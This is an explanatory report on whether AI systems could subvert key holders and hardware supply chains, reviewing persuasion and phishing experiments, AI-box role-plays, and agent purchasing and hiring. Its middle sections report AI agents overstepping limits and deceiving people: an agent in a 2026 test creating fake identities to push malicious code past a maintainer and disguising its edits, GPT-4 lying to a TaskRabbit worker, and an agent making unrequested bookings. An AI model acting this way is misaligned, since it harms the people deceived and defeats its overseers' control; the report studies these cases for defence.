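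Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered a follow-up survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. This fading would matter little to an attacker who needs only one approval by the end of the conversation.

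### Persuading people of something false

Someone guarding a key often has to decide a question of fact, such as whether a request is genuine, which has a right answer in a way that policy opinions don't. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on questions of fact in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

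| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude lowered participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points when it argued for the wrong answer, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did. Participants knew their partner might be an AI and its advice might not be helpful, so a general warning did not fully protect them. They still answered more than half of these questions correctly.

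Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in getting people to follow its advice, but its lead shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They followed the human persuaders' advice almost as often after similar failures as before. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than the human persuaders at misleading participants but not significantly more persuasive overall.

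Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did well partly because it expressed more certainty, using words such as "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues found that certainty didn't explain the AI's lead in the conversations they studied. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so certainty may help with quiz questions but not with politics.

In an earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, then checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims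 that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. An attacker therefore gains little from false claims as such, and someone who can check them could use them to catch the attacker. In the 2026 experiments, however, how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. A technician should notice more, because technicians know their equipment far better than most voters know a policy, but none of these experiments tested that.

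### Phishing by email and telephone

Persuaders in the policy and donation experiments argued openly for something, but phishing requires the recipient to believe a false story about who is writing and why. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent one simulated phishing email to each of 7,741 employees at a German university, as part of its regular security training, and counted who clicked on the link.

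| Type of message | Sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

The AI's personalised messages were clicked 2.4 times as often as the generic message that a person had written, and the messages that a person had personalised were clicked 2.4 times as often as the AI's. One senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote all 100 of these personalised messages, spending seven minutes on each and using the same information the AI had. With only 100 messages, their 24.2% click rate is imprecise. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 33%, which is still well above the AI's.

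The university's employees had all been warned about the exercise, and the researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, argues that the effect would be larger with stronger models and unprepared staff. That seems likely for the click rate, but the ratio of 2.4 may be too high. Most of the generic messages went to employees who had no usable public information online, so their messages could not be personalised. In smaller groups of employees who did have such information, generic messages had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, so some of the difference probably comes from who received which message.

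Having little information online did not protect employees much. Among those who received AI-personalised messages, the employees with the least public information clicked 12.7% of the time, which was above average. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, their messages kept fewer of the concrete details.

People wrote better messages, but the AI could write far more of them, at a cost of about three cents each. At seven minutes per message, writing to the 3,310 people the AI targeted would have taken the researcher about 386 hours.

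A smaller experiment found no difference between phishing emails written by AI and those written by human experts. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 people recruited around universities into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system produced alone, and 56% for AI emails that people could correct. The participants had signed up to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails, which must have made them more likely to click.

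With about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind each 54% could be anywhere from roughly a third to three-quarters, so the AI could be much better or much worse than the human experts. The comparison also favoured the AI, which tailored its emails to each person's projects and interests, while the human experts relied on more general knowledge of the recipient's field. In the German experiment, the person and the AI had the same information. Heiding and colleagues also used a better model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may explain some of the difference between the two experiments' results. Much stronger models have come out since both experiments, so neither result is a reliable guide to what the best AI systems can do now.

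The evidence on telephone calls is weaker because it relies on what people said they would do. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls, some with AI voices and some with human ones. Across five types of scam, 16.5% said they would or might do what the caller asked. The figure reached 36% for a caller posing as a relative in distress. The best AI voices were rated similarly to the human callers. Participants also mistook many of the human callers for AI, so they seem to have been suspicious of everyone rather than good at telling the two apart.

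A caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than whether the voice seemed human. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation rather than "superhuman" persuasion. They estimate that a scammer paying American wages would lose money on such calls, but that several of the AI systems could make them at a small profit. The lower cost would greatly help a criminal who needs thousands of victims, but an attacker interested in two particular card holders could already afford to pay a person to call them.

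### Does a click tell us anything about a key?

The main objection to applying these results to physical trust anchors is that the requests in the studies were much smaller. Participants who moved 14 points on a policy question gave up nothing, and those who donated gave up at most a pound. Clicking on a link takes a second and usually breaks no rule the person is thinking of. Someone who misuses an HSM card probably does it in front of witnesses, breaks a rule they have practised following, and could lose their job or go to prison.

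An average shift in opinion is also weak evidence about a decision with a high threshold. Suppose an employee's willingness to break the rule is 5 on a scale of 100, and they would act only at 90. Raising it by 14 points would be a considerable shift, but the employee still wouldn't act. The policy experiments also provide a small hint that knowledge helps people resist AI persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

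Researchers make similar points about their own work. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey in which people rated AI-written phishing messages, was not designed to estimate how often real phishing succeeds, because the participants knew the messages were simulated. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants chose to take part and talked to strangers, and that persuasion may work differently when more is at stake. They add that an AI system may be unable to reach its targets. This applies especially to a key holder who follows a script in a locked room with no chat window.

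The objection is strong against the claim that an AI could talk a loyal key holder into knowingly doing wrong. It is weaker against deception, because a deceived person doesn't think they are breaking a rule. The executives at Bybit believed they were approving a routine transfer. The quiz and phishing experiments resemble that kind of attack more closely than the policy debates do, though clicking a phishing link is only the first step in an attack.

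The objection also applies to human persuaders, whose success has been measured in similar experiments on students and office staff. Human social engineering has nonetheless worked against well-guarded organisations, as with the fake interviews before the Binance theft of October 2026, so the limits of these experiments don't show that it is harmless. If an AI system writes as persuasively as a skilled person, it can probably also carry out the attacks that a person can carry out by text. This reasoning doesn't extend to attacks that depend on meeting someone or on a real person's reputation.

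### Longer contact, trust and repeated attempts

Those who take the threat more seriously reply that a real attacker would not stop after 14 minutes, and that an AI system could spend weeks gaining somebody's trust before asking for anything. The best evidence for this comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether AI could replace the workers who run romance scams.

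In one experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners every day for a week. They believed both were people, but one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Volunteers complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human partners' requests, a difference of about six people. They also reported significantly more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. Several described it as a good listener.

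This is the only one of these experiments in which an AI built a relationship and then used it to get somebody to do something. But only 32 people enrolled, and ten of them dropped out. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters, and they recommended a different app from the AI. The volunteers had also agreed to get to know strangers online, whereas key holders have not, and careful organisations instruct them to report friendly messages from strangers.

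Trust can also work against the attacker. A colleague whom the key holder has known for years may start with an advantage that a stranger lacks. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage over human strangers may not extend to people their audience already knows and trusts. To use that kind of trust, an AI system would have to impersonate the colleague.

A third reply is that an AI system can make a great many attempts at little cost, even if each one is unlikely to succeed. Better messages also raise the chance that at least one person in an organisation clicks, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n if each of n people clicks independently with probability p. With the German click rates, this chance among 20 employees is about 57% for a generic message by a person and 88% for one that the AI has personalised. If only two people hold the cards, the figures are 8% and 19%.

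With so few targets, the attacker would have to approach the same people repeatedly. The evidence on whether repetition helps is mixed. In the hospital experiment on phishing training, many employees who had avoided seven messages clicked on the eighth, but those messages had different stories and apparent senders. The quiz takers dealt with the same partner, Claude, throughout, and trusted it less once they had caught it arguing for a wrong answer. An attacker who can return under a new name avoids that loss of trust, unless the targets discuss or report the earlier attempts.

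### The experiment that nobody has published

No published experiment has measured how often an AI system can get trained staff to break a rule that protects a key. The policy experiments compared AI systems with excellent human persuaders, but the participants risked at most a pound. The German experiment tested real employees at work, but with only a single email. The week-long experiment included both a relationship and a request, but the volunteers had no security rule to break. If a company or government has tested its own key holders against an AI system, it has not published the results.

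Such an experiment would need a comparison group that received the same requests from skilled people. Otherwise, researchers could not tell how much of the result was due to the AI and how much to a weak procedure. They would also have to deceive staff without damaging their trust in their employer or putting a working key at risk.

The hardest problem may be finding enough participants. If 100 key holders each faced one attempt and all refused, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, because a 3% chance of success would produce 100 refusals about one time in 20. The internet's root key has as few as 14 crypto officers. If all 14 refused, the same calculation would rule out only success rates above about 19%. A single organisation could therefore find out that its key holders are easy to persuade, but it would need to pool results with many others to show that they are not.

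## Have AI systems tried to win people over to act for them?

In July 2026 an AI agent invented several people and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code, but the developer refused. This is the clearest documented case of an AI system trying, without instructions to do so, to get a stranger to act for it. Before then, the evidence cited for this possibility was mostly a few role-plays and the story of one Google engineer.

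### The AI-box role-plays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, began the role-plays in 2002 to settle an argument with people who wanted to keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware that could only exchange text with its programmers. He thought a sufficiently intelligent system would talk a programmer into releasing it, however good the hardware was. When they replied that they could always say no, he offered to play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. The other player, the "gatekeeper", would get $10 for holding out.

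He won that game in March 2002 and another in July, with $20 at stake. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games against people who offered much larger stakes, in one example $5,000. He won one, lost two, and stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Yudkowsky never published the transcripts. He thought anyone who read the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. He has said only that he used no clever trick and did not bribe anyone.

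The results show that people can be wrong about their own resistance, since his first two gatekeepers had said they couldn't imagine what would persuade them. The office-key experiments in the Netherlands support the same conclusion with far more participants. But five games are very weak evidence of how often persuasion works. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

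Because of the secrecy, we also don't know why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have decided that a real AI in that position should go free, or only that losing the game would do some good, perhaps by making other people take the danger seriously. *About the AI box experiment*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Yudkowsky established only that he could persuade someone to post a message. Another sceptical essay, *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, compares gatekeepers with prison guards, who seldom release a prisoner just because the prisoner is cleverer than they are. A guard, like the holder of an HSM card, controls real access and has a job to lose. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

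Other players have had mixed results. The gatekeeper lost in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player did not get out and so lost under the rules, but the gatekeeper did grant access to hospital databases and live video from people's phones. A real system with such access might not need a formal release.

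Yudkowsky wrote the rules down after his second game, and they exclude most of the methods that worked at Bybit, Coinbase and Binance. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. A single gatekeeper has full authority to release the AI. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a real system might instead get out by persuading a night janitor with a phone. He suggested testing a committee whose members would all have to agree, which would resemble the quorum that protects many HSMs, but he left that version to others. The role-plays are therefore a demanding test of persuasion, but they provide no evidence about deception or groups.

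Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the proposal more systematically. They criticised various methods of controlling an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and found considerable challenges even with a system this limited. One difficulty is inherent in the idea, because nobody would build an oracle without meaning to act on some of its answers. Even if hardware restricts the system to text, it can still affect the world through its users.

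### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, who had worked at Google for seven years, most recently on its Responsible AI project, became convinced that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. He took this claim to the Washington Post in June 2022. Google put him on leave and then fired him in July, as Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* reported.

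Lemoine also acted on the model's behalf. He told WIRED that LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer, so he invited one to his house to talk to it. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… AI right* quotes him from that interview as saying that LaMDA "chose to retain his services" and that the lawyer then started filing documents for it. The lawyer later dropped the case. In Christian's *Google Engineer Says Lawyer Hired by “Sentient” AI Has Been “Scared Off” the Case*, Lemoine said that the lawyer began to fear disbarment after large firms threatened him.

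If Lemoine's account is right, conversations with a language model led an employee to bring in an outsider and take a public stand, for which he lost his job. No participant in the persuasion experiments gave up anything comparable. His case shows that this kind of influence is possible, but he was one person among all those who had talked to LaMDA, so it doesn't show that such influence is common. Google and other AI researchers also rejected his conclusion.

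It doesn't show that LaMDA was trying to recruit him. A language model learns to continue a conversation plausibly, and a request for a lawyer is a plausible reply in a conversation about the speaker's rights. Showing intent would require evidence that the system was working towards a result, for example by planning its messages in advance or trying another approach when one failed. The published accounts of LaMDA contain no such evidence.

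An employer might reasonably care about an AI system's influence on employees even if that influence is unintended. Edward Snowden's case suggests that conviction can lead an insider to break rules without being recruited, and a belief that an AI system deserves help could presumably do the same.

### The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The agent in the 2026 incident did plan its messages and change its approach. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which an agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of them, the agent took out-of-scope actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these 10 runs involved its model Mythos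 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it had wrongly connected with its task. The agent researched the people behind the project, created several fake identities, and used them to urge a maintainer, who decides which proposed changes to accept, to approve its change. It also sent deceptive messages to real people directly. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

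The challenger was a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, and two of the agent's accounts then disputed this. He told Reuters that their replies made him start to doubt his conclusion and that he hadn't realised they came from an AI. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used another AI model to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the request.

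AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, which it credits to human review and good security habits. It adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people's vigilance, as there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

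Like someone who approves a firmware update, the maintainer could put malicious code on other people's machines by making a wrong decision. But the project was public, so a stranger could inspect the change and object. When someone approves signatures inside a company, only colleagues can do this, and an attacker who writes to the approver privately may keep even them from finding out. The student's doubts are also a reason to be wary when several people give the same advice, because their agreement adds no evidence if one system controls them all.

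### How much did the test conditions matter?

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the permitted scope. The agents had no instructions to avoid deceiving people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that they were also not told to stay off the internet.

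The software developer Willison (2026) found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that describing an AI as "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind an incident. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the lack of monitoring in this and other recent incidents.

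These criticisms explain how the agent could reach real people, but not fully why it deceived them. AISI never asked for deception, and in some runs agents behaved this way even though they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. (The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in the same month were also looking for a way to pass a test, but they didn't persuade anyone.) Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour in several companies' models suggests a problem that is hard to fix.

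AISI points out that the public can't buy these models in the configurations it tested, so the incident is a poor guide to ordinary use. It is a better guide to deliberate misuse, because a criminal or a state directing an AI system would want it to have internet access and no filters, much as AISI arranged.

### Did the agent know that the people were real?

In August, AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to these questions for AISI in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

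During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools, so it couldn't harm anyone. It continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

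When they asked the model directly instead, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Whether the model "knew" therefore depends on whether we judge it by its answers or its actions. Asking a model what it would consider wrong could give a very misleading picture of what it does during a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, although many human developers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect that training which favours completing tasks is responsible, but they lacked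 the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. They also report that Anthropic found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning when the company analysed a separate incident of its own.

### Tests of newer models

The same researchers then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would attack outsiders unconnected with the task. The table shows the share of runs in which each model reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to those outsiders. It also shows the main reason each model gave in its reasoning when it did not go through with the attack.

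| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

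A model could deliver the code without trying to influence a human reviewer, so these figures don't measure how often models attempted persuasion. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mainly because of practical obstacles (see the last column). It might do so where the attack was easier.

The improvement from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's later models looks very large, but part of it may come from the models recognising the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the later models mentioned this much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overestimate what it would do to real people.

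Anthropic's own simulations suggest a smaller improvement. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The two sets of tests counted different things, so both results can be correct. Together they suggest that Mythos 5.1 is less likely to attack than Mythos 5, but they don't establish how much safer it is.

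An independent review may settle some of this. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the incident, and by October it was sharing the transcripts. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. METR has a separate agreement to investigate other incidents involving Anthropic's models. Anthropic says this agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to staff as well as transcripts.

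### No known insider

No public source describes an AI system winning over a key holder, technician or guard at a protected site, leaving aside people hired for ordinary errands. In July 2026 the agent approached software developers whom anyone on the internet could contact. AISI describes deception and social pressure but no bribe or threat, and nothing in its account suggests that the agent tried to persuade anyone to knowingly do wrong. The agent tried to convince the maintainer that the code was harmless.

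One refusal can't show how often people would refuse. A stranger had tested the code and warned the maintainer, and the result might have been different without that warning. The lack of known insiders also doesn't show that none exist. Agents capable of a sustained effort like this one are recent, and an insider can stay hidden for two decades, as Robert Hanssen did.

An AI recruiter could be even harder to identify. AISI knows what the agent did because it ran the test and had the logs, including the agent's reasoning. The student saw only two accounts arguing with him and thought they were people. An organisation that caught an employee acting on a stranger's messages would have the messages, but might not be able to tell whether a person or a machine had written them.

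## Can an AI system buy hardware or hire people?

In late 2026, an AI agent can buy ordinary goods online and advertise paid tasks to strangers, though its user normally has to approve each purchase. These abilities go beyond the messages and false identities that an agent used on a software maintainer in July. But neither ability is enough to get a device trusted at a protected site, where people still have to accept the delivery, check the device and connect it.

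### What agents may buy

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which the company launched on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises "a security check for every purchase". According to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. The payment network issues a substitute card number for the purchase only after this approval. The agent never sees the real number, so it can't use it elsewhere.

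OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). As with an HSM's policy, one careless limit would then affect every later purchase.

When Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September, it said the agent can fill out forms and negotiate for its user (quoted in Ortutay (2026), *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). More than 10 million people had used it by late October, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Meta says each purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. One payment option is a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase (GeekRadar (2026), *Meta launches Muse in the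 UK*). The retailer Walmart gives Muse its own profile, with a spending limit that the user sets (KBY Technologies, *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*).

These rules work only if the agent follows them. *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Meta employees have told the company that Muse took actions they had not requested, including a booking. This suggests that an agent can commit its user to something without asking. It doesn't establish that Muse got around the approval for purchases, because some bookings need no payment.

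An approval also protects users only if they understand the order. GeekRadar points out that an order can have the correct total but the wrong shoe size. Most people know less about network equipment than about shoes, so they would be more likely to miss a mistake in an equipment order. Some businesses refuse agents altogether. Constantin reports that Amazon stops them from buying on its site and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets.

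Approval screens mainly restrain an agent acting on its own, because a criminal who directs an agent can approve its purchases. That criminal could already buy the same equipment without AI, so the agent saves time but doesn't provide access to anything new.

### Hiring people

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people signed up within weeks. There was much less work available than one might expect from that number.

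Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through interfaces designed for software instead of through the website. People can use those interfaces too, so an AI didn't necessarily decide to post those tasks. An AI operating an ordinary browser may also have posted some of the other 204. The platform's records labelled almost every poster as human, including all those behind the 99 tasks, so a worker had no reliable way to tell who was hiring.

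YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied 779 tasks from 31 May, all but one on RentAHuman. Of these, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, under only 20 different names. The share looks much lower than in February, but the February study counted tasks by how they reached the site, while this one used the platform's label for whoever posted them. Neither measure can show whether a person was supervising.

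The median pay on RentAHuman in February was $25 per worker. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 295 of the 12,049 places on offer, about 2%, had been filled. One of the two researchers completed a small task as a test and was never paid. A reporter also earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). By the end of May, requesters had cancelled more than half of the 779 tasks. Two rival sites had one listing between them. YeckehZaare found little change in August.

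Agents can therefore hire people, but the market is small and unreliable. Nearly half of the tasks in May required someone to act in the physical world, which an AI system can't do for itself. But a stranger hired for an errand has no badge, card or safe combination. The marketplace could also screen its tasks better. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with only one false alarm. The site had no such screening when they studied it.

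### The TaskRabbit test of 2023

The best-known example of an AI hiring someone is much older, and researchers set up a large part of it. OpenAI described it in its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether an early version of the model could gather resources and copy itself. GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed to have poor eyesight.

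Melanie Mitchell's 2023 essay *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* examines the evaluators' fuller report. GPT-4 could not operate a web browser, so a researcher did that for it. A researcher also suggested using TaskRabbit and supplied the account. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. When the evaluators had it reason aloud, it concluded that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

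The test is good evidence that a 2023 model could invent a lie to help it finish a task, but poor evidence that it could hire anyone by itself. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at acquiring resources on its own. Agents in 2026 can use a browser without a researcher's help, but on mainstream services they still pay with a person's card.

### Why buying a device doesn't get it trusted

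If somebody buys the same model of HSM that a software company uses to sign its updates, the new device can't sign anything that the company's customers would accept. It comes without the signing key, which is in the company's device, and loading the key from a backup requires the people who control the backup. A new network switch is similarly useless to an attacker until somebody connects it to the right network.

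Several people normally handle a device before it becomes part of a protected system. The table shows a typical sequence, though organisations divide the work differently and a small one may give several of these jobs to one person.

| Step | Who decides | What the person checks | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | Buyer | Whether the manufacturer has authorised the seller | Where the seller got this particular device |
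| Receiving inspection | Receiving clerk | Whether the model and serial number match the order | A copied label |
| Tamper evidence | Custodian of the equipment | Whether the numbered seals are intact and are the ones the manufacturer used | Changes made before anyone applied the seals |
| Device certificate | Security engineer | Whether the device can prove who made it | Some changes made after it left the factory |
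| Installation | Installer, with a manager's approval | Whether this is the device that passed the earlier checks | A flaw that all the earlier checks missed |

The device certificate is the hardest of these to imitate. During manufacture, the device gets a private key that stays inside it, and the manufacturer signs a certificate that links the matching public key to the device's model and serial number. When the device arrives, the engineer's computer sends it a random number, which the device signs with its private key. The computer then checks the signature against the certificate. A counterfeiter can copy the certificate, which isn't secret, but a device without the private key can't sign the number. Replaying an old answer also fails, because the number is different each time.

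A buyer can also check the parts inside a device. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), a NIST practice guide, shows how a manufacturer can sign a list of a computer's components for the buyer to compare with what arrives. If someone replaced a component in transit, the computer should no longer match the list. But a repair also causes a mismatch, so somebody has to judge the mismatch, as with an unexpected TPM measurement.

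The five checks may not be independent. If the buyer chooses a dishonest seller, and the clerk and custodian get their serial numbers and seal numbers from that seller, a bad device can pass all three checks because each relies on the seller. The numbers have to come from the manufacturer by a separate route, as they do when IANA checks a new HSM. The engineer also needs to get the manufacturer's public key from the manufacturer, not from a document in the box.

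An AI system that can deceive people could try to influence any of these decisions, but it would usually need several of them to be decided in its favour. If it got someone hired under a false name, as North Korea has done, that person would handle only one step unless the organisation had assigned several steps to the same employee.

### The counterfeit Cisco equipment

Onur Aksoy's companies sold counterfeit Cisco network equipment for years, and some of it ended up in US military systems. Aksoy ran at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay. According to the US Justice Department's announcement of his sentence in May 2024, the companies imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong with counterfeit Cisco labels. They took in more than $100 million.

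The devices were typically older, cheaper Cisco products, some of which previous owners had sold or thrown away. Counterfeiters in China altered them to look like new and more expensive models. They often added pirated Cisco software and poor-quality parts, including parts that bypassed Cisco's check that the hardware was genuine. They packed the devices in counterfeit boxes that looked as if Cisco had sealed them.

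Hospitals, schools, government agencies and the military used the equipment. The Justice Department says investigators found it in classified information systems and in systems supporting military aircraft, including the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters and the B-52 bomber. Many of the devices failed or malfunctioned, which cost some users tens of thousands of dollars.

The announcement gives much more detail about the storefronts and the eventual users than about the purchases that connected them. Nothing in it suggests that Aksoy recruited or bribed anyone at a military site. The equipment arrived as an ordinary purchase, and the people who installed it presumably thought it was genuine.

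Other checks caught some of the counterfeit devices. US customs officers seized about 180 shipments on their way to Aksoy's companies between 2014 and 2022, and he responded to some of the seizures with paperwork under a false name. Cisco sent him seven letters between 2014 and 2019 demanding that he stop. His lawyer replied to at least two of them with documents Aksoy had forged. Federal agents searched his warehouse in July 2021 and seized 1,156 counterfeit devices. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and was sentenced to six and a half years in prison.

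The first check, on the supplier, was the most likely to have kept the equipment out. A buyer who accepted only Cisco and its authorised sellers would not have ordered from an unknown storefront. If an authorised seller had itself bought from Aksoy, the buyer would have needed a second check, such as asking Cisco whether it had made a device with that serial number and who it had sold it to. Inspecting the boxes and labels would have helped little, because the counterfeiters had put most of their effort into them.

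Relying on the device's own software would have been risky too. *The Fake Cisco* (2020), a report by the security company F-Secure, describes how two counterfeit switches from a different case also bypassed the check for genuine hardware. Their owner noticed a problem only when a software update stopped them from working. F-Secure found no backdoor in the switches, and the Justice Department prosecuted Aksoy for fraud and counterfeiting, not spying.

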